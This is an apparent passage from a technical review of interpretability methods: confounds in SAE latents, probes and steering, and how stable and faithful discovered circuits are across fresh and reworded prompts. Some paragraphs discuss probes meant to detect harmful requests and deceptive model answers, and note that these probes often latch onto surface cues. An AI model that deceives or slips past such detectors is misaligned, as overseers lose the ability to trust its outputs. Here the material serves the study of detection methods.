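One way to try to avoid the problem is to compare good reasoning with bad reasoning, so that both sets contain reasoning. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues tried this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), using solutions that a model had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They treated 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2 as good and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad, then trained an SAE on both.

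Nagilla and colleagues selected latents to separate the two prompt sets, and these latents produced very clean clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score over all 16,384 latents was 0.005. They warn that the high score is double dipping because it comes from the same data they used to pick the latents.

They also found that good and bad solutions differed in format and length. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words. A classifier given only the words and phrases in the text, without activations, had an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. A classifier given only length, the presence of a boxed answer, and whether the reasoning section had been closed reached 0.70. Testing on the held-out solutions could not reveal this confound because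 they had the same differences in boxed answers and length.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly separate complete solutions from incomplete ones. This is plausible, but a text classifier only shows that completeness was available as a cue. Testing whether the latents rely on it would require comparing good and bad solutions that are equally complete.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) removed the suspected cue in *False Sense of Security*, a study of probes for harmful requests. Their probes scored above 98% on a random 20% of the data. On two new collections of harmful requests, probes trained on a different collection recognised between 0% and 43%. Random guessing would get half of them right, so the probes must have been sorting the prompts by something other than harm.

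They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had learned the phrasing of requests in the harmful datasets. Even if the model also represents harmfulness itself, a probe could fit the training data without using that representation.

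### Moving to new datasets

Researchers can edit the text to test for a cue only if they already suspect it. A dataset from another source may lack cues that nobody thought of, but if a feature fails there, the failure is harder to interpret.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks and compared probes built on SAE latents with ordinary probes. For eight of the tasks, they also had a test set with a deliberate change, such as a translation. SAE probes often performed worse on these sets than logistic regression on the activations. In one task, a latent identified sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC dropped to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. The latent activated on the English phrase but not at all on the French one.

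This is different from the problem with "Wait". Both sets in the living-room task were in English, so language was not a confound. The latent was good at detecting something narrower than the researchers might have assumed, and prompts in one language could not reveal that. Kantamneni and colleagues also removed seemingly irrelevant latents from three of their probes. This improved the AUROC by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, far less than the probes had lost, so they concluded that confounds were not the main reason for the failures.

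In one dataset, a latent distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation. This was a clear confound, because the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. An ordinary probe had picked up the same cue.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) searched 131,000 latents of a Gemma 2 SAE for ones that indicate whether the model can answer a question. The search used five-fold cross-validation on 2,000 prompts from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. The best latents were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for an ordinary probe.

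Transfer to other datasets varied. Several latents did well on equations, where a question is unanswerable if a variable has no given value. Some did as well as the probe on another set of questions about passages, and a few worked on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. Accuracy was poor on yes/no questions. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference, so a test that changed only the instructions would have missed these failures.

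When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found latents with over 80% accuracy on every one. Luck can't explain this, since the best of 131,000 useless latents would reach only about 60% on the smaller datasets. But the search on SQuAD had selected different latents. Poor transfer alone doesn't show whether SQuAD's unanswerable questions are unusual in some way or the model has several features for different kinds of unanswerable question and none for all of them.

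Good transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for deception trained on one subject, such as geography, had a perfect AUROC on others, such as science. But all the subjects used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive answers explained 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes worked.

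Yoo and Skapars (2026) got more encouraging results in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* by restricting a probe to a few of the main directions along which its training activations vary. With the right directions, the probe did almost as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. To choose directions in advance, they had a language model read the examples that activated each direction most and least, then judge whether the direction looked like a general sign of deception. This closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best achievable result on one dataset, but only 25% on another. The directions an ordinary probe relied on most seemed to represent surface features of its training data.

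### Steering on unseen prompts

Steering directions can fail on held-out prompts even when those prompts come from the same dataset. Tan and colleagues built directions for 40 behaviours, using 40% of each dataset to calculate the direction, 10% to tune settings and 50% to test. They measured how fast the logit difference between the two answers rose as they added more of the direction. Most directions worked on average, but the effect varied greatly between prompts. For several behaviours, steering moved the logit difference the wrong way on nearly half of the test prompts.

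Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B" stood for the behaviour, and likewise "Yes" or "No", which removed these cues from the average difference between the two prompt sets. Yet some directions still worked much better when the desired answer was "A", and others when it was "B". An average over the held-out prompts would hide this, so researchers should report results for each format separately.

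Tan and colleagues also tested prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering was somewhat weaker on these prompts, but the directions that had worked best without the instructions generally still worked best. The rank correlation between results with and without the instructions was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. A direction that works on ordinary held-out prompts therefore has a reasonable chance of still working when the instructions change.

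*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering failed most often because the prompt's own activations pointed away from the concept direction, which accounted for 30% to 90% of failed prompts. The paper attributes this to the model not representing the concept on those prompts, but the direction could also have captured something other than the concept.

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tried to remove confounds before testing. They looked for SAE latents that predict wrong answers in eight multiple-choice datasets, and split the original questions 60/20/20 into discovery, validation and test sets. They presented each question in three templates and four answer orders. They then ranked the latents separately by how strongly they depended on the template, the letter of the correct answer, the answer order and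 properties of the text, and rejected any latent in the top 20% of any ranking.

On the test questions, changing the latents that passed the screening shifted the model's preferences more than changing randomly chosen active latents did, at least when the researchers made the change within the question or the answer options. But it rarely corrected a wrong answer, and the direction of the effect varied across templates and answer orders. Even after screening, the researchers could not say whether a given latent pushes the model towards right or wrong answers.

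They also report that 95.5% of the latents selected by an earlier method failed their screen. However, a screen based on rankings rejects many latents by design. If the four rankings were unrelated, 59% of all latents would fail in any one setting. The earlier method's latents still look worse than that baseline, but by less than the 95.5% figure alone suggests.

### Choosing the right held-out prompts

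A random split is the right way to test whether a latent was selected by chance, as long as the search doesn't use the held-out prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) does this with five-fold cross-validation to measure the effect of ablating the selected latents. Passing this test supports the claim that the latents matter for prompts from the same source. If a latent fails, there is no point in testing it for confounds.

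Held-out prompts can reveal a confound only if the concept and the cue don't always appear together. The most informative set includes prompts with both, with only the concept, with only the cue, and with neither. To find cues to test, researchers can train a classifier on the text alone and check which words or formats separate the two original prompt sets. As with any confirmation set, they should settle on the finding before using the held-out prompts.

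Prompts from a new source are the best available check for cues nobody has identified, but they only help if the new source doesn't share those cues. *Rift*'s subjects all shared a template, so perfect transfer between them could not rule out a cue in the template. Researchers who want to claim a general feature for reasoning, harm or deception therefore need all three kinds of test. A random split is enough if they claim only that a latent separates two particular collections of text.

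## Whether a circuit survives a fresh sample of the same kind of prompt

A researcher who has found a circuit on one set of prompts can score it, unchanged, on a fresh set of the same kind to test whether it still reproduces the model's behaviour. The researcher can also repeat the whole search on the fresh set to see whether it picks the same edges. So far, unchanged circuits have reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts much more reliably than repeated searches have found the same edges.

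### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually compare two lists of edges by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|.

If searches on two samples of IOI prompts each return 100 edges, and 80 edges are on both lists, the lists contain 120 different edges, so the Jaccard index is J = 80 / 120 = 0.67. J is lower than the share of each circuit's edges that are also in the other, here 80%, so published J values can make circuits seem less similar than they are. When two circuits of equal size have J = 0.5, each contains two thirds of the other's edges.

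The Jaccard overlap, J, also depends on the size of the circuits. If a 100-edge circuit contains all of a 50-edge circuit, J is only 0.5. In a circuit of six edges, replacing a single edge lowers J from 1 to 0.71. Chance contributes more when circuits are large. Two random selections of 3% of a model's edges have a J of about 0.015, and two random selections of 30% have a J of about 0.18.

### How much an edge's effect varies between prompts

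Edges can drop out of a circuit because their effects differ from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the population score of an edge e as an expected value,

μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)].

S is the effect of patching edge e on the clean prompt x with its value from the corrupted prompt x′. The expected value covers every pair of prompts the task could produce, and researchers estimate it by averaging S over their sample.

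To see how much S varies, Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately on every prompt for two tasks, IOI and *greater-than*. In the *greater-than* task, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and the model should continue with a number above 41. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean. Scores from edge attribution patching, the fast approximation, varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

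These figures describe single prompts, and averages vary much less. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, its average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of only about 3% of the mean. But a circuit search has to set a cutoff in the ranking, and edges near it can have almost equal scores. If one edge's true average is 2% higher than another's and their errors are independent, it will rank below the other in about a third of samples that size.

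The number of edges that enter or leave the circuit from one sample to the next depends on how close together the scores are near the cutoff. Suppose an edge's mean score is inversely proportional to its rank, and its standard deviation across prompts equals that mean. Two circuits of 200 edges, from separate samples of 1,000 prompts, would then overlap by about 0.96, or by about 0.89 with 100 prompts per sample. Overlaps far below these values suggest that the scores near the cutoff are much closer together, or vary much more, than this simple model assumes.

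### A hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues used a *bootstrap* to measure the overlap. They created 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with replacement, so each new dataset repeated some prompts and left out others. They ran the entire search on each one. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, with three tasks: IOI, greater-than and *subject-verb agreement*, in which "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", not "is".

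Averaged over all models and tasks, two bootstrap circuits had an overlap of 0.56, which means that circuits of similar size shared roughly 72% of their edges. The average *circuit error* was 0.44, meaning that the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. Circuits were less stable in Llama than in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes fell into separate clusters, which could mean that the model has several distinct circuits for a task or just that a few borderline edges appear in some bootstrap circuits but not others.

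The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found on newly generated datasets had an average overlap of 0.79, which was higher than for bootstrap datasets. They take this as a sign that the mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt than to sampling noise. But a new dataset has as much sampling noise as a bootstrap dataset of the same size, so part of the difference may come from the sizes of the datasets.

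The high circuit error is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. In one of the Llama models, the circuits had between 3 and 33 edges. Those for IOI had at most 12 and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. A circuit like this doesn't reproduce the behaviour, so it shouldn't be presented as a finding, and we can't infer much from its instability about circuits that do work. The error also doesn't measure held-out performance, because the formula averages over the dataset the bootstrap samples came from.

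Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They acknowledge that the measure gives every edge the same weight, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by edges that hardly matter.

### Scoring edges more consistently

Some of the instability may come from the scoring formula. EAP-IG, the refinement of edge attribution patching by Hanna and colleagues, multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient over K small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step:

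EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ g_k

CEAP score = Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here a_k is the activation at step k, and g_k is the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

The two methods' scores can differ, as in this example adapted from the paper's. Over three steps, edge A's activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. Edge A therefore changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total activation change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3, which gives 10/9. Edge B's activation changes by 1 in each step with a gradient of 1/3, so it changes the output by 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect.

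Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't. A language model is more complicated than such a sum, so they also tested both methods on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, searched for a circuit on each sample, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template. The circuits CEAP found overlapped with each other about as much as those EAP-IG found, or more.

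A method could achieve perfect overlap by returning the same circuit for every task. Wu and colleagues therefore also checked faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. CEAP's circuits were faithful, but not reliably more so than EAP-IG's, even though CEAP chose edges more consistently.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can score very badly on an individual prompt. Wu and colleagues measure this by *unfaithfulness*, the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1. For one subject-verb template in GPT-2 small, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one scored about 20. Averaging over prompts couldn't have caused this, because Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. On the same prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.27, while a larger circuit scored about 80.

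They argue that such scores come mainly from the division in the faithfulness formula. If the full model's output metric hardly changes between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, the researcher divides by a number close to zero. This change is the "response" in the table, where both prompts are invented.

| Prompt | Full model's response | Circuit's response | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
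| A | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The circuit is further from the model on prompt B, but its unfaithfulness score is 40 times higher on prompt A. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern. The worst scores came from prompts with a very small response, while the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts with a large response.

Division doesn't fully explain the failures. When the model responds weakly, its most important edges contribute much less than usual, while minor edges contribute about the same. A circuit of fixed size then leaves out a larger share of the total. A claim that the circuit explains the model's output on every prompt would therefore still be doubtful, even if the failures are smaller than they look.

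The same problem affects averages over a test set. The average unfaithfulness of prompts A and B is 10.25, nearly all of it from A. Wu and colleagues prefer to add up the responses before dividing, which gives a faithfulness of 0.46 / 0.51 = 0.90. This is more sensible, but it hides that the circuit responded too strongly to one prompt and too weakly to the other. Reporting the average size of the gap, here 0.225, would reveal both errors.

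### Different edges, same behaviour

Makou and colleagues tested both edges and behaviour on a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence of random words, such as A B C D … A B C, and should continue with D. They drew the words from four bands, grouped by how often they occur in the model's training text, and added a mixed control condition. For each of the five conditions, they generated three datasets from freshly drawn words. They then used ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' method, to search for a circuit on each dataset. ACDC removes an edge if patching it barely changes the output.

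With five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits. Each search used 1,050 prompts, and each circuit was tested on 225 others. The cutoff for removing edges had been chosen on separate validation prompts, so the test prompts were properly held out.

The last column of the table shows a circuit's accuracy on test prompts from a different dataset in the same band, divided by its accuracy on test prompts from its own dataset.

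| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches of a band, yet the circuits performed as well on each other's test prompts as on their own.

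Circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, by a small but statistically reliable amount. This could mean that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. If these extra edges were specialised, they should mainly help with words from their own band. In the 1.4B model, they helped almost as much on the other bands, raising accuracy by 73 percentage points there and by 76 on their own band. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

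Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization* because the circuits look specialised, but their behaviour doesn't reliably reflect this. They also found that the circuits share a core. In the models above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict, because in the 1.4B model those edges alone recovered only 14%.

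The researchers attribute this to redundancy. If two edges carry the same information, the search can remove either one as long as the other remains, and a small difference between samples can decide which one it removes. They also checked that their methods could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the circuits for the two cues differed in both edges and behaviour.

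The circuits are equally accurate on average, but one may fail on a prompt where another succeeds. In the models above 70M, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Average accuracy ranged from about 88% to 96%, depending on the model, so two circuits with unrelated errors would agree about as often, on 79% to 92% of prompts. Word frequency doesn't seem to explain the disagreements, since circuits from different frequency bands agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same band.

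### Keeping whole nodes or single edges

Researchers can easily miss these differences because many evaluate circuits by node. Suppose a circuit contains 2 of an attention head's 200 outgoing edges. In an edge-level evaluation, the researcher leaves those 2 edges clean and patches the other 198. In a node-level evaluation, the head counts as part of the circuit, so all 200 stay clean. The score then includes the effect of 198 edges that are outside the circuit.

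Makou and colleagues compared the two evaluations on the edges found in all five conditions. This strict core had an accuracy of 12% to 62% when evaluated by edge and 51% to 99% when evaluated by node. The difference reached 85 percentage points in the 1.4B model, where a circuit that fails on most prompts looked nearly perfect when evaluated by node.

Node-level evaluation is fair if the claim is about nodes, such as Wang and colleagues' claim that 26 attention heads carry out the IOI task. It can't support a claim about particular edges, because two circuits with the same nodes and completely different edges would get identical scores, even on fresh prompts.

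### What has survived when only the behaviour replicates

Whether a finding has survived depends on what the researcher claimed. The claim "These 2,000 edges are enough for the model to copy a sequence" survives if the same circuit, unchanged, is still faithful on new prompts, even if another search might have found a different one. "The model copies sequences through these 2,000 edges" is a stronger claim. If a second sample leads to a different list of edges that works equally well, the researcher has no good reason to prefer the first.

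The copying circuits in all four of the larger Pythia models would count as unstable by the 0.8 standard that Méloux and colleagues suggest, even though their accuracy carried over almost perfectly. The standard is reasonable for claims about specific edges, but it would wrongly rule out a claim that a circuit is sufficient. High overlap can also mislead. Hanna and colleagues concluded that overlap is no substitute for faithfulness after two search methods both found circuits that overlapped heavily with reference circuits, but one method's circuits were more faithful.

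Claims that two tasks or two kinds of prompt use different circuits need a baseline for how much circuits overlap when the kind of prompt stays the same. An overlap of 0.366 between circuits for rare and common words is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because two circuits for the same kind of word overlap by only 0.385. Researchers who compare circuits should therefore repeat each search on a fresh sample and test each circuit on the other's prompts.

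A researcher who wants to name particular edges can run several searches and keep the edges that recur. When Makou and colleagues kept the edges found in at least two of their three searches, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. The resulting circuit is a new finding selected using all of the samples, so it needs to be confirmed on a separate set of prompts.

### Hypothesis tests for a fixed circuit

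Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for a circuit that someone has already chosen. Three of them compare it with an ideal circuit:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower. The researchers allow the probability to be anywhere between 40% and 60%.
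- *Independence*: once the researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing a useless edge. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit, assume that these are useless, and measure the effect of removing edges from them.

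The three tests covered six circuits from earlier research. The two circuits in models built to contain a known circuit passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences in a small model passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the greater-than circuit's edges could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

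Failing these tests is more informative than passing them, because a circuit passes unless the data show that it isn't ideal. Suppose the full model beats a circuit on 14 of 20 prompts. If the true rate were 60%, which the equivalence test allows, the full model would win on at least 14 prompts 25% of the time, so the circuit passes. The same 70% rate on 200 prompts would be clear evidence against the circuit. The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of each win, so a circuit could pass by winning narrowly on half of the prompts and losing badly on the rest. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit.

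A circuit passes another of their tests only if the evidence shows that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary, though still far from ideal. However, the p-value accounts only for chance in which random circuits the researchers drew. It treats the faithfulness scores as exact, so it doesn't show that the result would hold on other prompts.

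The equivalence and independence tests account for the choice of prompts if the prompts are a random sample from the task and had no influence on the circuit. Running the tests on the discovery set breaks the second condition and makes the equivalence test easier to pass. The tests therefore need many held-out prompts.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee about a circuit's edges. They delete each discovery prompt with a fixed probability p, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep an edge only if they are confident that the search would select it in more than a fraction τ of such runs. For IOI, they set τ to 0.90 and p to 0.95 with 100 discovery prompts, so a typical run used about five prompts.

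The guarantee concerns changes to the discovery set. Suppose someone replaces nine of the 100 prompts. In 0.95⁹ = 63% of runs, the random deletion removes all nine, and the search gets exactly the same prompts as before. The replacements can therefore affect at most 37% of runs. An edge that the search selected in over 90% of runs will still be selected in over 53%, which is a majority. With ten replacements, the worst case falls just below half. In general, the number of changes an edge can withstand is

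r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

This holds for any nine additions, deletions or replacements, however unusual the new prompts are. It works with any search method that ignores the order of the prompts.

However, a fresh sample would replace nearly all of the 100 prompts, and the guarantee covers changes to only nine. The proof also shows only that an edge still appears in a majority of runs. An edge that drops from 91% of runs to 54% would miss the 90% cutoff, so repeating the full procedure on the changed dataset could still leave it out. The guarantee also doesn't measure how well the selected edges work, so a search that always returned the same useless circuit would still receive a perfect certificate.

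For other language tasks, Anani and colleagues raise p to 0.99 and report guarantees of 42 to 59 changes. With 100 discovery prompts, a run at that setting keeps one prompt on average, and by this rule 37% of runs would keep none. Certification therefore depends partly on what the search returns when it has no prompts.

They also tested GPT-2 small on held-out prompts of the same kind. On IOI, the certified circuit and an ordinary EAP-IG circuit both answered every prompt correctly, but the certified one used 13% of the model's edges and the ordinary one 30%. On greater-than, the figures were 1% and 4%. This suggests that many of the unstable edges were unnecessary. But the researchers tried nine combinations of p and τ and reported the most accurate one on each set of test prompts, choosing the smallest circuit if there was a tie. Because they used the test prompts to help choose the circuits,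 the reduction in size may be smaller on new prompts.

Their results for images are harder to judge because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own category. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. On the same ImageNet images that the researchers had used to find the circuits, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy and ordinary ones 83%. On ImageNet-A, a separate collection of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, certified circuits reached 94% and ordinary ones 60%, while the full model reached only 7%.

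### Discovery prompts against held-out prompts

The simplest test would be to score one frozen circuit on its discovery prompts and on fresh prompts from the same source, then report both numbers. Such comparisons are hard to find. Hanna and colleagues describe no split between the prompts they used to score edges and those they used to measure faithfulness. The accuracy ratios from Makou and colleagues come closest, but they compare two sets of held-out prompts, so they show that a circuit does equally well across new samples but not how much its score fell from the discovery prompts.

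With large samples from a prompt generator, a circuit's score probably drops only slightly on fresh prompts. The edges included by luck are mostly those near the cutoff, and each contributes little. Suppose such edges supply a tenth of a circuit's total effect, and luck inflates their scores by 5%. The circuit's measured effect is then about 0.5% too high. With 20 discovery prompts instead of 1,000, sampling errors are about seven times as large, so the same edges would inflate the total by about 3.5%. Luck would also affect edges further from the cutoff, which contribute more. Publishing both the discovery score and the fresh-sample score is therefore most useful for a study of a rare behaviour with only a few dozen prompts.

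## Whether a circuit survives rewording, and what a single-prompt circuit can claim

A circuit that works on new prompts from its own template may not describe the model on reworded prompts. When Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions of the same task, each version's circuit worked on the other's prompts in only 43. A claim about a whole task therefore needs a test on wordings that weren't used to find the circuit. Some researchers make claims only about a single prompt, which need a different kind of test.

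### Holding out templates instead of prompts

Suppose a researcher generates 1,500 prompts from 15 templates and holds out a random third. Each template then supplies about 67 discovery prompts and 33 held-out prompts. The held-out prompts contain new names and places but no new sentence patterns, so a circuit that depends on a word all 15 templates share, such as "gave", will still pass the held-out test.

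If the researcher instead searches with ten templates and holds out the other five, the result is evidence about new sentence patterns, but from a very small sample. A circuit that works on all five could still fail on up to 45% of other templates, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With 15 successes out of 15, the limit is 18%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 out of 59. These figures also assume that the templates are a random draw from the wordings the claim covers, which is unlikely if one person wrote them all in one sitting.

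Researchers can hold out a subject, a language or a level of difficulty in the same way. With difficulty, the result can depend on whether they hold out the harder or the easier prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit that Rai and colleagues found on IOI prompts with two people had a faithfulness of 0.57 on prompts with three people, where a circuit found on three-person prompts scored 0.98. The three-person circuit also scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the two-person circuit's 0.90. Someone who searched for a circuit on three-person prompts and tested it on two-person prompts would have concluded that the number of people makes no difference.

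An average over templates can hide a failure on some of them. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on prompts with both name orders scored 0.73 on a mixed test set but only 0.40 on prompts that mention the recipient first.

### The IOI circuit on altered prompts

Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as an algorithm that finds all the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. Their "DoubleIO" prompts mention John and Mary in the opening clause as usual, then add "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink. Both names now occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no name to output. "TripleIO" prompts add another sentence about Mary.

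They tested the original circuit, unchanged, on 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is simply the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

GPT-2 small still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on these prompts, but by a smaller margin. At the average logit difference for TripleIO, the model makes "Mary" about 3 times as likely as the wrong name, while the circuit makes it about 24 times as likely. The circuit does so much better than the model that it can't be a good description of what the model is doing.

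Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way researchers evaluate the circuit. On the original prompts, only the second "John" mattered to the heads that detect a repeated name, so the circuit includes a path to them only from that word. Researchers evaluate the circuit by ablating all other paths, including any from the second "Mary". The heads then receive evidence only that "John" is repeated, and the circuit gets the right answer every time. In the full model, one of the heads splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". This could not show up on the original prompts, because "Mary" occurs only once in them.

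When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original attention heads again. The edge overlap was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, and the new edges came from the extra words. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair as a claim about which heads take part, but the original list of paths was incomplete, and the three-step algorithm doesn't explain how the model handles the new prompts. Wang and colleagues had already tried very similar prompts on the full model, though not on the circuit.

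### Transfer between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues tested rewording on a much larger scale, with 32 versions of four tasks: 7 of IOI, 17 of entity binding, 5 of addition and 3 of continuing a repeated sequence. In *entity binding*, a prompt lists which object is in which box, for example a key in box D and a rose in box C, and ends with "Box D contains the", which the model should complete with "key". The versions differ in difficulty, sentence structure or subject matter. Eight of the entity-binding versions list eight objects and differ only in which object the model must name. One version of IOI replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

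Each version had 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts. The researchers used EAP-IG to search for a circuit on each version in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the top 5% of edges. They left out tasks that a model couldn't do, and paired only versions that differed in one respect.

To decide whether the circuit from version i works on version j, they compared it with version j's own circuit:

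shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j).

Here f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on test prompts D. Both terms use the same prompts, so a version on which every circuit scores badly doesn't automatically count as a failed transfer.

A small shortfall could still be due to which 200 prompts were in the test set. Rai and colleagues therefore estimated a *noise floor* for each version. They drew two samples with replacement from its test prompts and recorded the difference between the same circuit's scores on the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the floors of both versions. On a scale where 100 points is a faithfulness of 1, the median floor was 5.6 points and the range was 1.3 to 21.9. They dropped one further pair because its floor was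 about 122 points.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The 136 pairs were each tested in both directions, and 100 of the 272 transfers failed. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Circuits found on one phrasing of an addition problem, such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?", scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on the other phrasings, so rewording made almost no difference there.

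One of the largest drops was in Qwen, on prompts that ask about the last of eight objects. The circuit found on those prompts scored 0.93 on them, and the circuit for the first object scored 0.27. Rai and colleagues describe this as the first-object circuit falling from 0.93 on its own prompts, but their full results give it only 0.80 there. The 66-point gap between the two circuits on the last-object prompts is still correct.

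The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. They include the change from names to "Person X" and "Person Y" in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the lettered prompts, compared with 0.83 for the lettered circuit. The lettered circuit fell short by 13 points on the prompts with names. Some of the other failures were marginal, including one shortfall of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

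The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. But the noise floor keeps the circuit fixed, so it accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the circuit search. Qwen's circuit for three-object prompts scored only 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the circuits for other numbers of objects scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on theirs. It also fell short on the prompts for every other number of objects, by 26 to 62 points. This one circuit accounts for six one-way results, and the most likely explanation is that the search on three-object prompts went badly. Running each search twice on the same version would show how often two equally legitimate circuits fail this test.

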